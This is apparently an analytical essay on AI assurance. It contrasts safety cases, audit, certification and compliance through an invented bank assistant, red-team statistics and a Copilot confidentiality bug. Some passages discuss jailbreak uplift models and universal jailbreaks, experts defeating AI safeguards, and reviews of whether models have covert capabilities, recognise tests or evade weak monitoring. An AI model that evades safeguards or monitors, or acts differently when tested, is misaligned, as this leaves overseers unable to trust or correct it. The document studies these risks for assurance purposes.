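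Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model, "some of which are false", though they argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. The model assumes, for example, that attempts are independent and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Independence fails if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that works on any request, because every attacker can then use it at once. When Clymer and colleagues simulate this with their sample figures, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, which leaves enough time if the developer keeps a promise to fix the problem or restrict access within one month. They chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily, and a real developer would have to show that it could act within that time.

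The result depends heavily on judgement. The example relies on "expert assessment" alone at several points where the argument needs evidence, and Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The example still improves on a bare list of successful jailbreaks, because a critic who thinks attackers are more patient than the model assumes can change f(*t*) and check whether the conclusion still holds.

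The bank couldn't use this argument for its permission check. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of case is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm. A customer can lose an account through one forbidden change of phone number, so slowing the attacker down is not enough.

### Low risk with weak evidence for the safeguards

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm, or because safeguards would stop it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls these an inability safety case and a control safety case. Until August, the bank could make a strong inability case about cards, because the assistant had no tool for ordering them.

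Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses both kinds of argument. It makes eight numbered claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings, including that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and that mitigations would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment. It also lists ways the assessment could be wrong. For example, the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, or may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

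METR published a review of that section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

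Anthropic's conclusion may therefore be right even though the evidence for its safeguards is weak. This matters for the next model because the inability argument weakens as capabilities grow, and Anthropic will then need evidence about safeguards that Jurkovic and colleagues did not find in the report. The bank went through the same change on a small scale in August, when the new tool invalidated its inability argument about cards and the bank had no control in place to rely on instead.

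Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access for its November review of the risks from AI that speeds up AI research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it disagreed with Anthropic on a point that the overall rating doesn't show, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

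Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet do much better. She argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies do not make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. This is a good reason to distrust a confident safety case about loss of control. It is a weak objection to the engineer's case, because testers know how to send a forbidden request and see whether it takes effect.

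### When the case becomes paperwork

The best-known objection to assurance cases comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

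In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the key dangers. He concluded that if its producers had used proper skill and care, they would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated writing the case as a box-ticking exercise.

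The same assumption is tempting in AI. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assessed an earlier Anthropic model, METR based part of its confidence on several weeks of deployment without a major incident. This is real evidence, and METR did not rely on it alone. But a bank whose log shows no wrongful changes could easily rely on that record instead of looking for faults, as the people responsible for the Nimrod's safety did.

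Having an independent adviser did not prevent the Nimrod safety case from failing either. Haddon-Cave found that the adviser, QinetiQ, shared responsibility for the failure. An outside adviser helps only by examining the evidence and objecting when it is poor, so one who ranks high on Srivastava's scale of independence still needs to read the work.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in many of the ministry's other safety cases. They were too long, and their writers set out to show that equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it dangerous. He proposed replacing them with "Risk Cases", which Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* describes as succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority, according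 to the *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). A finished safety case also goes out of date, so Clymer and colleagues treat it as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification".

These remedies make a bad case easier to spot, but they can't make its writers curious. Haddon-Cave (2017) told Britain's nuclear industry that building a safety case can be tedious or rewarding, depending on one's attitude. The bank can't order its staff to adopt the right attitude, but it can assign someone to look for failures. The engineer who looks after the permission check should write its case, in a page or two, because she knows how the check works. Someone outside her reporting line should then try to defeat the check, and the board should treat a successful attempt as good work.

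## Where do the boundaries lie, and who may do which work?

Suppose the bank's board wants an outsider to challenge the engineer's case, and the purchasing department invites bids for "AI assurance". An accounting firm offers an audit with a formal opinion. A consultancy offers to check whether the assistant treats some groups of customers worse than others. A university team offers to interview everyone involved and recommend improvements. A security firm offers to send forbidden requests to the permission check and report whether any take effect. All four can truthfully call their work assurance, but only the security firm's offer is certain to include a test of the permission check.

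### What different professions mean by assurance

Accountants have the strictest rules about who may give assurance. APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), from the Australian version of the accountants' international standard, defines an assurance engagement by three parties. A practitioner gathers evidence, judges a subject against criteria and reaches a conclusion. A second party is responsible for the subject. The third party is the intended users, whose confidence the conclusion is meant to increase. An audit of a company's accounts is one example. The definition is useful because it makes it clear who is judging whose work. Under this definition, an engineer who vouches for her own permission check gives no assurance, however good her evidence.

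ICPAU's *Guidelines on Conducting Assurance Engagements*, from Uganda's accountancy institute, notes that people commonly use "assurance" more loosely than accountants do, to mean any work that gives the recipient confidence. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) is nearly as broad, defining AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Its techniques include risk assessment, compliance audit, conformity assessment and formal verification, which often uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a requirement. It lists certification as one way to communicate the results. A ministry that wants one policy for a whole industry needs a term this broad, but a buyer who writes "assurance" into a contract could receive any of these things.

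*Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), separates compliance assurance from risk assurance. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard, and includes audit and certification. Risk assurance is an open-ended investigation of how a system works and what harm it could do, and includes red-teaming. CDEI warns that people often expect one to serve the other's purpose. The bank's audit compared the check with agreed criteria, so it was unlikely to find a danger that nobody had thought to include in them.

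The 2024 guide goes further and says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Taken literally, that would make much red-teaming count as advice. But assurance doesn't always need a published standard. The claim that no more than one forbidden request in 1,000 takes effect is specific enough for a test to disprove, even though no standards body has written it down.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, chose the word "assurance" because they associate "audit" with looking back, punishing and enforcing rules. They wanted a term for work that is forward-looking, possibly voluntary and meant to improve the system. Their method has a chart of responsibilities, interview questions for each role, a rubric for scoring the system and a template for the report. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool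 for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They see the results as early evidence that the method is usable and finds real problems.

Kim and colleagues say they borrow their distinction from accounting, where, as they describe it, an audit checks records and assurance also examines the processes that produce them. The accountants' own standard, however, treats an audit as a kind of assurance. The friendlier tone may still be useful, since staff are likely to speak more openly to someone who has come to help. But an assessor who keeps working with a team to reduce its risks will eventually be judging the results of her own advice.

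"Assurance" is used here as security engineers use it, to mean justified confidence in a specific claim. This definition fits the bank's question, which is about a specific claim, and requires the bank to ask for grounds. The accountants' kinds of assurance are always written with their adjectives, as "reasonable assurance" and "limited assurance". The engineers' definition does not settle who should judge the grounds, and the accountants' three-party model is a better guide to that.

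### The five activities compared

| Activity | Object | Criteria | Who performs it | Period covered | Output | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The organisation's risks and the controls they call for | The board's risk appetite, within the law | The board and the managers it appoints | From the decision until someone changes it | Decisions, policies, named owners | Managers and staff |
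| Compliance | Whatever an obligation covers | Law, contract, standard or internal policy | The organisation itself | Whatever the obligation specifies | Records, findings, filings | Regulators, customers, the board |
| Audit | The systems and activities in the agreed scope | Criteria fixed beforehand | An internal or external auditor | A stated date or past period | A report with a conclusion | The board, customers, regulators |
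| Certification | A named management system, product or person | A published standard | A third party | Until the expiry date, often with checks in between | A certificate | Customers and business partners |
| Assurance | A specific claim | The threshold in the claim | Those who know the system, with a separate challenger | The configuration and time stated in the claim | Claim, argument, evidence and assumptions | Whoever decides whether to run the system |

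The same evidence can serve several activities. If the engineer sends 3,000 forbidden requests to the check and it blocks all of them, she can cite the log in her assurance case, an auditor can examine it against a criterion, and an executive can mention the test in the next filing. Each of them also has to show something more. The engineer must show that the tested configuration is still running, the auditor must show that the log is complete, and the executive must show that the test meets the regulator's requirement.

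### The Three Lines Model

The IIA, the Institute of Internal Auditors, publishes a widely used scheme for dividing such work within an organisation. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), an article from a risk-software company, reports that a British financial regulator had already found many firms using "three lines of defence" in 2003. The IIA dropped "defence" in 2020, on the view that organisations also need to take risks. Its 2020 text distinguishes these roles:

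- The governing body, usually a board, sets the risk appetite and oversees everyone else.
- The first line delivers products and services and manages the risks. At the bank, it includes the assistant's developers.
- The second line consists of specialists in areas such as compliance and information security, who advise, monitor, test and challenge the first line.
- The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board and is independent of management.
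- External assurance providers add checks that regulators, managers or the board ask for.

On 8 July 2026, the IIA published a new version of its statement of position on the Three Lines Model, written mainly for boards (*Statements of Position*, 2026). The new version keeps the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

The board is responsible for governance and delegates much of the work to managers. The first line has to comply with the bank's obligations, and a compliance department in the second line helps and checks but doesn't take over that duty. Either the bank's own auditors, who are the third line, or a hired outside firm can do an audit, but certification always comes from outside the bank.

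Assurance in the engineers' sense does not belong to any one line. A first-line engineer can write the claim and collect evidence, a second-line specialist can test it, and an internal auditor or outsider can verify the result. The risk is that each line does its own job properly but nobody keeps the claim up to date. The board should therefore name one person who must revisit the case whenever the assistant changes.

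The lines describe roles, so one department or even one person can have duties in both the first and second lines. However, the IIA warns that the second line is "never fully independent from management", whoever it reports to, because its advice and challenge inform management's decisions.

### What independence gains and costs

An engineer who forgot the card tool when she built the check may forget it again when she decides what to test. She may also want the release to go ahead on time. Even if she is scrupulous, the board can't know that, which is one reason accountants' ethical rules cover appearances too. Under MIA's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian version of the standard, firms should protect both "independence of mind and independence in appearance". If a threat to either is more than trivial, the firm must remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level.

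Independence makes it more likely that an assessor will report a fault, but it can make her less likely to find one. For the board to learn of a fault, both have to happen:

P(board learns of it) = P(assessor finds it) × P(assessor reports it, having found it).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insider would find a certain fault 80% of the time but report it fully in only half of those cases. The board would then learn of it 40% of the time. An outsider who sees only documents might find the fault 30% of the time and report it fully in 95% of those cases, so the board would learn of it about 29% of the time. If the bank gives her the running system and an engineer to answer questions, and she then finds the fault 70% of the time, that figure rises to about 67%. An organisation that hires an independent assessor but limits her access may get less information than its own staff could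 provide.

Outsiders often struggle to get that access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, cannot compel developers to share them. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how the White House reportedly asked developers in September to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days, but until then it could not test those models, despite its skill and independence.

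Internal auditors have a stronger position, since the IIA's model gives them unrestricted access to people and data. However, IIA-Australia's *Connecting the dots* (2026) reports a warning from leaders of the profession that audit functions have sometimes isolated themselves by overemphasising independence. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) recommends that audit, risk and compliance teams share what they know while keeping their separate roles. It cites a survey of nearly 2,000 professionals in which only 9% said their organisation had a mature arrangement of this kind.

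The bank can give an outside assessor facts without taking part in her judgement. The engineer should give her the code, the list of tools and a test account. She should write her own list of attacks before she reads the engineer's, so that she doesn't overlook the same ones. The engineer may correct factual errors in the report, but the assessor decides the conclusion.

### Four hard cases

**An internal red team that reports to the head of the product** does assurance work. The board should take the failures it reports seriously but give less weight to a clean result, because the product head has a reason to narrow a test or play down a failure and no obvious reason to invent one. CDEI does not require independence for risk assurance. That is reasonable when the product head uses the findings to improve the product, but less so when the board relies on them.

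*The Three Lines Intertwined*, an article in the IIA's magazine *Internal Auditor*, observes that second-line testing teams with mature methods often resemble audit functions, but good methods do not change who can edit the report. The IIA's model allows the heads of second-line teams to report directly to the board, so the bank could give the red team that reporting line without hiring anyone. If it can't, the team should at least choose its own targets and send the board the same report it sends the product head.

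An auditor who runs her own attacks is still auditing if the attacks test a criterion that she and the bank agreed on and she uses the results in her conclusion. Sending a forbidden request to test a check doesn't make her responsible for that check. She would lose her independence if she chose the repair and then gave an opinion on it the following year.

To give an opinion on the whole year, she still needs the records of software changes. If she also discovers a dangerous attack that no criterion covers, she should warn the board separately from her opinion. The board needs to act on that warning even if her opinion is clean.

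The bank should refuse to let a consultant certify controls that the consultant designed. Certification is by definition independent of the provider, so the resulting document would be a supplier's declaration about its own work. The IIA similarly requires internal auditors to decline to give assurance on activities for which they are, or recently were, responsible.

The consultant may understand the controls better than anyone else, which is a good reason to have it help write the assurance case. Somebody else can then judge the case, even though a second firm would cost more. Using a separate team from the same consultancy would not solve the problem. Its members might keep an open mind, but refusing the certificate would still embarrass their employer, and the bank's customers could not tell whether that had influenced them.

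Suppose a regulator required banks to file an assurance case for every AI assistant each year. Filing the case would be compliance, but judging whether the evidence justified the claim would still be assurance. A bank could meet the filing requirement with a case whose argument failed, as the argument in the Nimrod's safety case did.

Such a law could still do good, because some banks would examine their controls for the first time. But it would also encourage them to write whatever the regulator accepts and to examine nothing outside the law's scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A better law would fund regulators who can recognise and reject a weak case, and would require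 a new case on a fixed date and after any important change to the system.

### Do the distinctions mainly help sellers?

A sceptic could object that "checking" would do for most of these activities, and that the extra words help people sell extra services. There is some evidence for the second point. HITRUST, which sells security certification, promotes its AI product in *Understanding The Difference Between AI Security Assurance and AI Governance*. HITRUST says its assessment proves whether AI systems are secure, while ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how organisations govern AI.

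HITRUST profits if readers accept this contrast, but it is right that ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum performance for a filter or permission check. Its claim about its own product goes too far, because passing tests shows only that controls withstood particular attacks on particular dates. HITRUST also advertises that 99.41% of its certified environments are free of breaches, but without the rate for comparable uncertified organisations, this figure does not show that certification reduced breaches.

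Protecht suggests that a less charitable reader could see the IIA's July documents as an attempt to extend internal audit into work that risk departments already do. Protecht also has an interest in that dispute, because it sells software to risk departments.

These interests are a reason to distrust claims about particular products. The distinctions are still worth keeping if people make worse decisions without them, which can happen, as the bank example illustrates. Its managers could truthfully say in November that the assistant had been tested, declared and audited. A manager who thought of all three as "checking" would have seen no reason to look at the card tool. The distinctions also restrict sellers, because a customer who understands them can ask HITRUST what its certificate leaves out.

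Nobody needs a separate department or supplier for each activity. A small company's director can set the rules, keep the records and commission the tests herself. She needs outsiders only for certification and for judging work in which she has a stake.

### Who is available to do the work

Competent outsiders are in short supply. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which employs about 12,500 people, but independent providers make up a relatively small part of it. The roadmap describes several shortages:

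- **Skills.** Assessors may need to understand machine learning, law and governance. Firms have trouble finding such people and mostly train auditors themselves.
- **Standards.** Technical standards are still developing, so it is unclear what systems and their assessors should have to meet. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no organisation with accreditation from UKAS issues them.
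- **Access.** Clients hold back information because they fear for trade secrets or security, or don't know what an assessor needs.

The roadmap lists what assessors may need to see, from documents about management to training data and the model's internal parameters. To judge the bank's permission check, an assessor would want the list of tools, the records of software changes and permission to send requests, but she wouldn't need the training data.

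The government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms. It chose to start with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two and worried that certifying a process might suggest a consensus that did not yet exist. It promised a consortium to prepare the new profession, a skills framework, a map of the information assessors need, and an £11 million innovation fund due to open in spring 2026.

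Progress since then has been real but slow. The consortium started in June 2026 for an initial year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, and its members include UKAS and the standards body BSI. Work on a code of ethics, the skills framework and the information map was still under way, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), a notice for a September meeting. The meeting was also due to discuss what the fund should prioritise as it opened for applications.

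Much of the fund's money may already be committed. In January the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to develop better ways of testing AI. A notice on Find a Tender (2026), the government's procurement service, puts the contract at £10.5 million before tax. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If the contract comes out of that sum, little would remain for other applicants. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, reports that the centre was collecting evidence until 9 October on which testing problems to tackle first.

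On 30 November, Buckley (2026) wrote in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* that delivery of the roadmap was "well underway". She works for techUK, a trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, so she has some reason to be positive. She also lists basic work that remains, such as finding out where essential services use AI and who is responsible for it.

The UK has no professional body that sets standards for this work, so the bank can't choose among its four bidders by looking for a recognised professional qualification. It can ask each bidder who would do the work, which similar controls those people have tested and what access they need. A bidder that doesn't ask for access to the running assistant probably can't tell the bank whether the permission check works.

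## Why can three passed checks leave it unknown whether a control works now?

By November the bank's managers hold three favourable documents. Testers failed to break the permission check in February, the regulator has raised no objection to the April filing, and the auditor gave a clean opinion on the year to 30 June. Even if everyone involved was honest and competent, the managers can't tell from these documents whether an attacker could use the assistant against another customer's account today.

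### What 300 failed attacks prove

The red-team report contains the most direct evidence, because the testers sent forbidden requests to the check and recorded what happened. The check refused all 300 attempts. This rules out high failure rates but does not mean the rate is zero.

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt gets through. If the attempts are independent and all have the same chance, the probability that *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

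(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 attempts, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

A 1% attack success rate that a tester would consider low is high for a bank. An attacker with a script could send the assistant 100,000 hostile requests a month, which equals its monthly number of customer conversations. At 1%, about 1,000 of them would succeed. The true number may well be zero, but nobody can tell from the report whether it is zero or 1,000. To lower the bound to one success a month at that volume, the testers would have needed 300,000 attempts without a success.

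The bound also holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose the testers had 15 ideas and tried 20 wordings of each, and that all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The 300 attempts then count as only 15 tests, and the upper bound is about 18%. This matters especially for the permission check, which compares account numbers and ignores wording. A report that gives the number of attempts should therefore also describe how they differed.

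### Attackers choose what to send

Even with 300 independent attempts, the bound applies only to the mix of attacks that the testers used. Let *s*(*a*) be the chance that attack *a* gets through, *q*(*a*) its share of the testers' attempts and *r*(*a*) its share of the real attackers' attempts. Then

success rate in the test = Σ *q*(*a*) *s*(*a*),

success rate in real use = Σ *r*(*a*) *s*(*a*).

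The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the success rate for the testers' mix of attacks. The bound applies to real use only if attackers choose their attacks in the same proportions, and they have good reason not to. Suppose one attack in every 1,000 in the testers' mix always works and the rest fail. There is a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) that 300 random attempts would all miss it. An attacker drawing from the same mix would find it after 1,000 attempts on average and could then use it every time, raising their success rate from 0.1% to 100% without any change to the assistant.

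If the testers never try a kind of attack, *q*(*a*) is zero, and more attempts of other kinds provide no information about that attack. February's testers sent no requests while the servers were overloaded, so their report gives no upper bound on how often the check fails during an overload, which an attacker might be able to cause.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes tests of the safeguards that AI companies use against misuse. The institute's experts got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Some safeguards had become much stronger. Of two systems released six months apart, one took over seven hours of expert effort to defeat, compared with ten minutes for the other. But protection varied between companies and between types of misuse, and more capable models were not reliably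 better protected.

If the experts had stopped after five hours, they could have reported that the stronger system withstood every attack. Whether a system passes depends partly on how long the testers keep trying, which a count of blocked attempts doesn't show. The bank should therefore ask its own testers how many hours they spent and why they stopped. The comparison covers only two systems and one heavily defended type of misuse, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts.

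Test design can also mislead people about how well monitors work. On 23 November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a case study of how one component of an evaluation can undermine claims that monitors are reliable. A good score for the bank's fraud monitor is therefore incomplete without a description of the attacks used to test it.

### Five gaps between a document and the control

Statistics can't make up for testing the wrong thing or testing too long ago. Five gaps can arise between a favourable document and the current state of a control, and all five arise at the bank between February and November.

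| Gap | What has happened | When it opens at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | Someone examined something other than the control that is running | February |
| Wrong criteria | Someone judged the control, or its paperwork, by a different question from the reader's | April |
| Missed failure | The control failed, but not in any of the cases in the sample | May |
| Elapsed time | The evidence stops at a date, and the reader wants to know about a later one | February for the test, April for the filing, 1 July for the audit |
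| Changed dependencies | Something that the control relies on has changed since the check | August |

Suppose the February testers worked on a copy of the assistant so that no real customer could lose an account, but nobody recorded whether the copy had the same settings as the live system. If the live check approved requests whenever it was slow to answer, while the copy's check refused them, the test result would be wrong for the assistant that customers use.

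Well-resourced testers run into the same problem. The UK institute found a general weakness in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against malicious cyber requests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration issue prevented the institute from verifying the final version. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness, but the institute's results apply to the earlier safeguards, so customers cannot use them to determine whether the final version works.

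The April filing met the regulator's criterion because a test had taken place. A manager who sees "controls tested: yes" on a summary could easily assume that the controls passed.

Suppose an overloaded server lets requests through unchecked for two days in May. An auditor who examines 25 randomly chosen days, rather than comparing all the year's records, will probably miss both. Her evidence can properly support a clean opinion even though the control failed during the period the opinion covers. Managers can't discover the failure from her report, but they can work out from her sample how likely she was to miss a failure that short.

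The audit's evidence stops at 30 June, so it won't show a fault that appears in July. Time alone doesn't damage the permission check, but attackers can learn new techniques, which matters more for the input filter. By November, the test is nine months old, the filing is seven months old, and the audit's evidence is more than four months old.

The card-ordering tool creates the last gap in August. The check's code stays the same, but the check relies on every tool sending its requests through it, and the card-ordering tool does not.

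A careful reader of the documents could find some of these gaps. The red-team report should mention the copy, and the filing's wording makes its criterion clear. But the documents can't reveal the card tool, because all three predate it. To find it, the managers would need the list of software releases since February.

### Why three passes don't add up to one strong one

Three independent checks can be much more reliable than one. If each had a 20% chance of missing a particular fault, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). The managers may be reasoning similarly when they take comfort from having three documents.

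The calculation works only if each check could have found the fault and any misses would have unrelated causes. The evidence for all three of the bank's checks ended before August, so none of them could have found the missing route for card orders, and the chance that all three would miss it was 100%.

Bayes' rule shows how much the documents should change a manager's mind:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(documents | check covers cards) / P(documents | check does not).

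The documents would be identical whether or not the developers had routed the card tool through the check, so the two probabilities are equal. Their ratio is 1, and the odds do not change. At most, a manager might infer from the documents that the bank is generally careful and its developers are therefore less likely to forget a step like this.

The same documents remain useful for the older tool. The check refused forbidden changes of contact details in February, and it probably still does if nobody has altered its code, its settings or the login system. A manager could reasonably be fairly confident about phone numbers and have no idea about cards. The documents wouldn't prompt her to separate the two, because the assistant had only one tool when they were written.

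### How fast a test result goes out of date

Besides the card tool, the bank might make many other changes over nine months, such as revising a prompt, moving to a new version of the supplier's model, adjusting a setting or replacing part of the login system. Most of these won't affect the permission check, but any of them could mean that February's result no longer applies.

Suppose the bank makes four relevant changes a month, and each has a 5% chance of invalidating the result. Invalidating changes then arrive at an average rate of 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 a month. If they arrive at random, the chance that none has occurred after *t* months is exp(−0.2*t*). After six months, it is

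exp(−0.2 × 6) = exp(−1.2) ≈ 0.30.

The result therefore has about a 30% chance of still holding. If there were exactly 24 changes, each with a 95% chance of leaving the result intact, the chance would be 29%. The chance drops below 90% 16 days after the test, and by November, nine months after the test, it is about 17%.

These are invented numbers, and the calculation rests on several assumptions:

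- The rate of change is constant, and every change carries the same risk.
- Changes affect the result independently of one another.
- Nobody repeats the test, and no later change happens to make an invalid result valid again.
- The bank doesn't know which changes did the damage.

The answer depends heavily on the risk per change. If that risk is 1% instead of 5%, the result has a 79% chance of still holding after six months, and if it is 10%, the chance is 9%. The answer also depends on whether the risks are independent. If the four changes go out together in one monthly release, and each release has a 5% chance of invalidating the result, the result has a 74% chance of still holding after six months. A bank that wanted to use such a formula would have to estimate the risk from its own history, by repeating old tests after releases and counting how often the results changed.

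The bank has little public data to go on. Chauvin and colleagues found suspected changes in hosted models that work out to roughly one per endpoint every 20 months. If the bank's supplier is typical, its hosted model would account for very few of the four changes a month. Most would come from the bank's own developers, whose releases the bank can at least list.

An invalid result no longer supports a claim about the control, though the control may still be working perfectly. Once the bank learns of a particular change, it should stop using the average. An engineer who knows about the card tool can see without a formula that February's test cannot support the claim that every tool goes through the check. The formula is for the managers, who know that the developers have made changes but not what those changes were.

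### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software, went through a similar sequence in 2025 and 2026. Users can ask it questions in Copilot Chat, and it searches their emails and files for the answers.

In March 2025, Mastermind, a certifier accredited by the International Accreditation Service, certified Copilot and Copilot Chat under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems (Bell, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*). Bell, who works for Microsoft, writes that the certificate confirms that a third party has validated how Microsoft applies the framework and capabilities it needs to manage the risks of developing, deploying and operating Copilot. This claim is about how Microsoft manages risk, which fits a standard for management systems. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023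 overview* adds that customers who need certification themselves must hire an assessor to examine their own controls and use of Copilot.

One control available to customers is a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that bars Copilot from processing emails and documents the organisation has labelled "Confidential". Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes what should happen. The author sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of the label.

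The author ran that test after Microsoft repaired a fault. On 21 January 2026, customers had reported that Copilot Chat was summarising confidential emails despite the rule. The emails were in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders, and other folders don't appear to have been affected. Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue".

The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that on 3 February, once Microsoft had logged the problem, it identified the cause and began to deploy a fix within three hours. By then, 13 days had passed since customers first reported the fault. The first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", and the problem went largely unnoticed until the news site BleepingComputer covered it two weeks later. TechInformed reports that by 20 February the fix had reached most of the affected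 environments.

Microsoft has not disclosed how many customers or emails the fault affected, or when it began. The Stack could not establish whether 21 January was the date of a faulty update or only of the first complaints. If an update broke the rule in January, a customer could have tested it properly in December and seen it work, but the result would no longer have held a month later because a dependency had changed. If the fault had been there from the start, a December test that passed must have missed the failure in the two folders.

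The test would not have been hard. Office 365 IT Pros points out that confidential messages do end up in the Sent Items folder, so it seems an obvious place to look. Yet the author, who writes about this software for administrators, had not noticed the fault, even though Microsoft listed the author's organisation as affected. By the time a reader's comment drew attention to it, the fix had arrived. The Project Bunny test therefore shows only that the rule worked for that message in February, not whether it worked in January.

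### Who could see the emails

In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson said the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The company explained that the user had written the emails and that they were stored in the user's own folders. It said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but accepted that Copilot, which is designed to exclude protected content, had not behaved as intended.

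Microsoft's statement is plausible, and none of the published accounts describes anyone reading another person's mail. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* refers to unauthorised access to private emails and breaches of privacy, but gives no evidence that an outsider saw anything. Before the statement, The Stack had asked whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations or left them, and received no answer.

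Even if the statement is correct, it is about a different control. Access controls decide which people may open an email. The DLP rule decides whether Copilot may process it, and a customer might need that rule because it has promised a client that no AI will handle the client's documents. For that customer, the control failed every time Copilot summarised a labelled email, whoever was reading. The policies were intact in that nobody had altered them, but Copilot did not follow them. In the terms of the bank's permission check example, the control existed and its specification was sound, but it was not operating on every request.

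### The audit in March

Microsoft's next ISO/IEC 42001 audit came within weeks of the fix. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues* reports that an external auditor carried it out in March 2026, after an internal audit by Microsoft. The auditor recorded no nonconformities and suggested no improvements, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. Microsoft announced the result on 28 May in a post reproduced in CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*.

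Microsoft calls this a recertification. Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* also uses that word, but describes the audit itself as a surveillance audit. "Surveillance audit" is probably more accurate, since the certificate was only a year into its normal three-year term. A surveillance audit usually covers less than a full audit.

Most of the five gaps help explain how an auditor could find nothing wrong so soon after a security control had failed.

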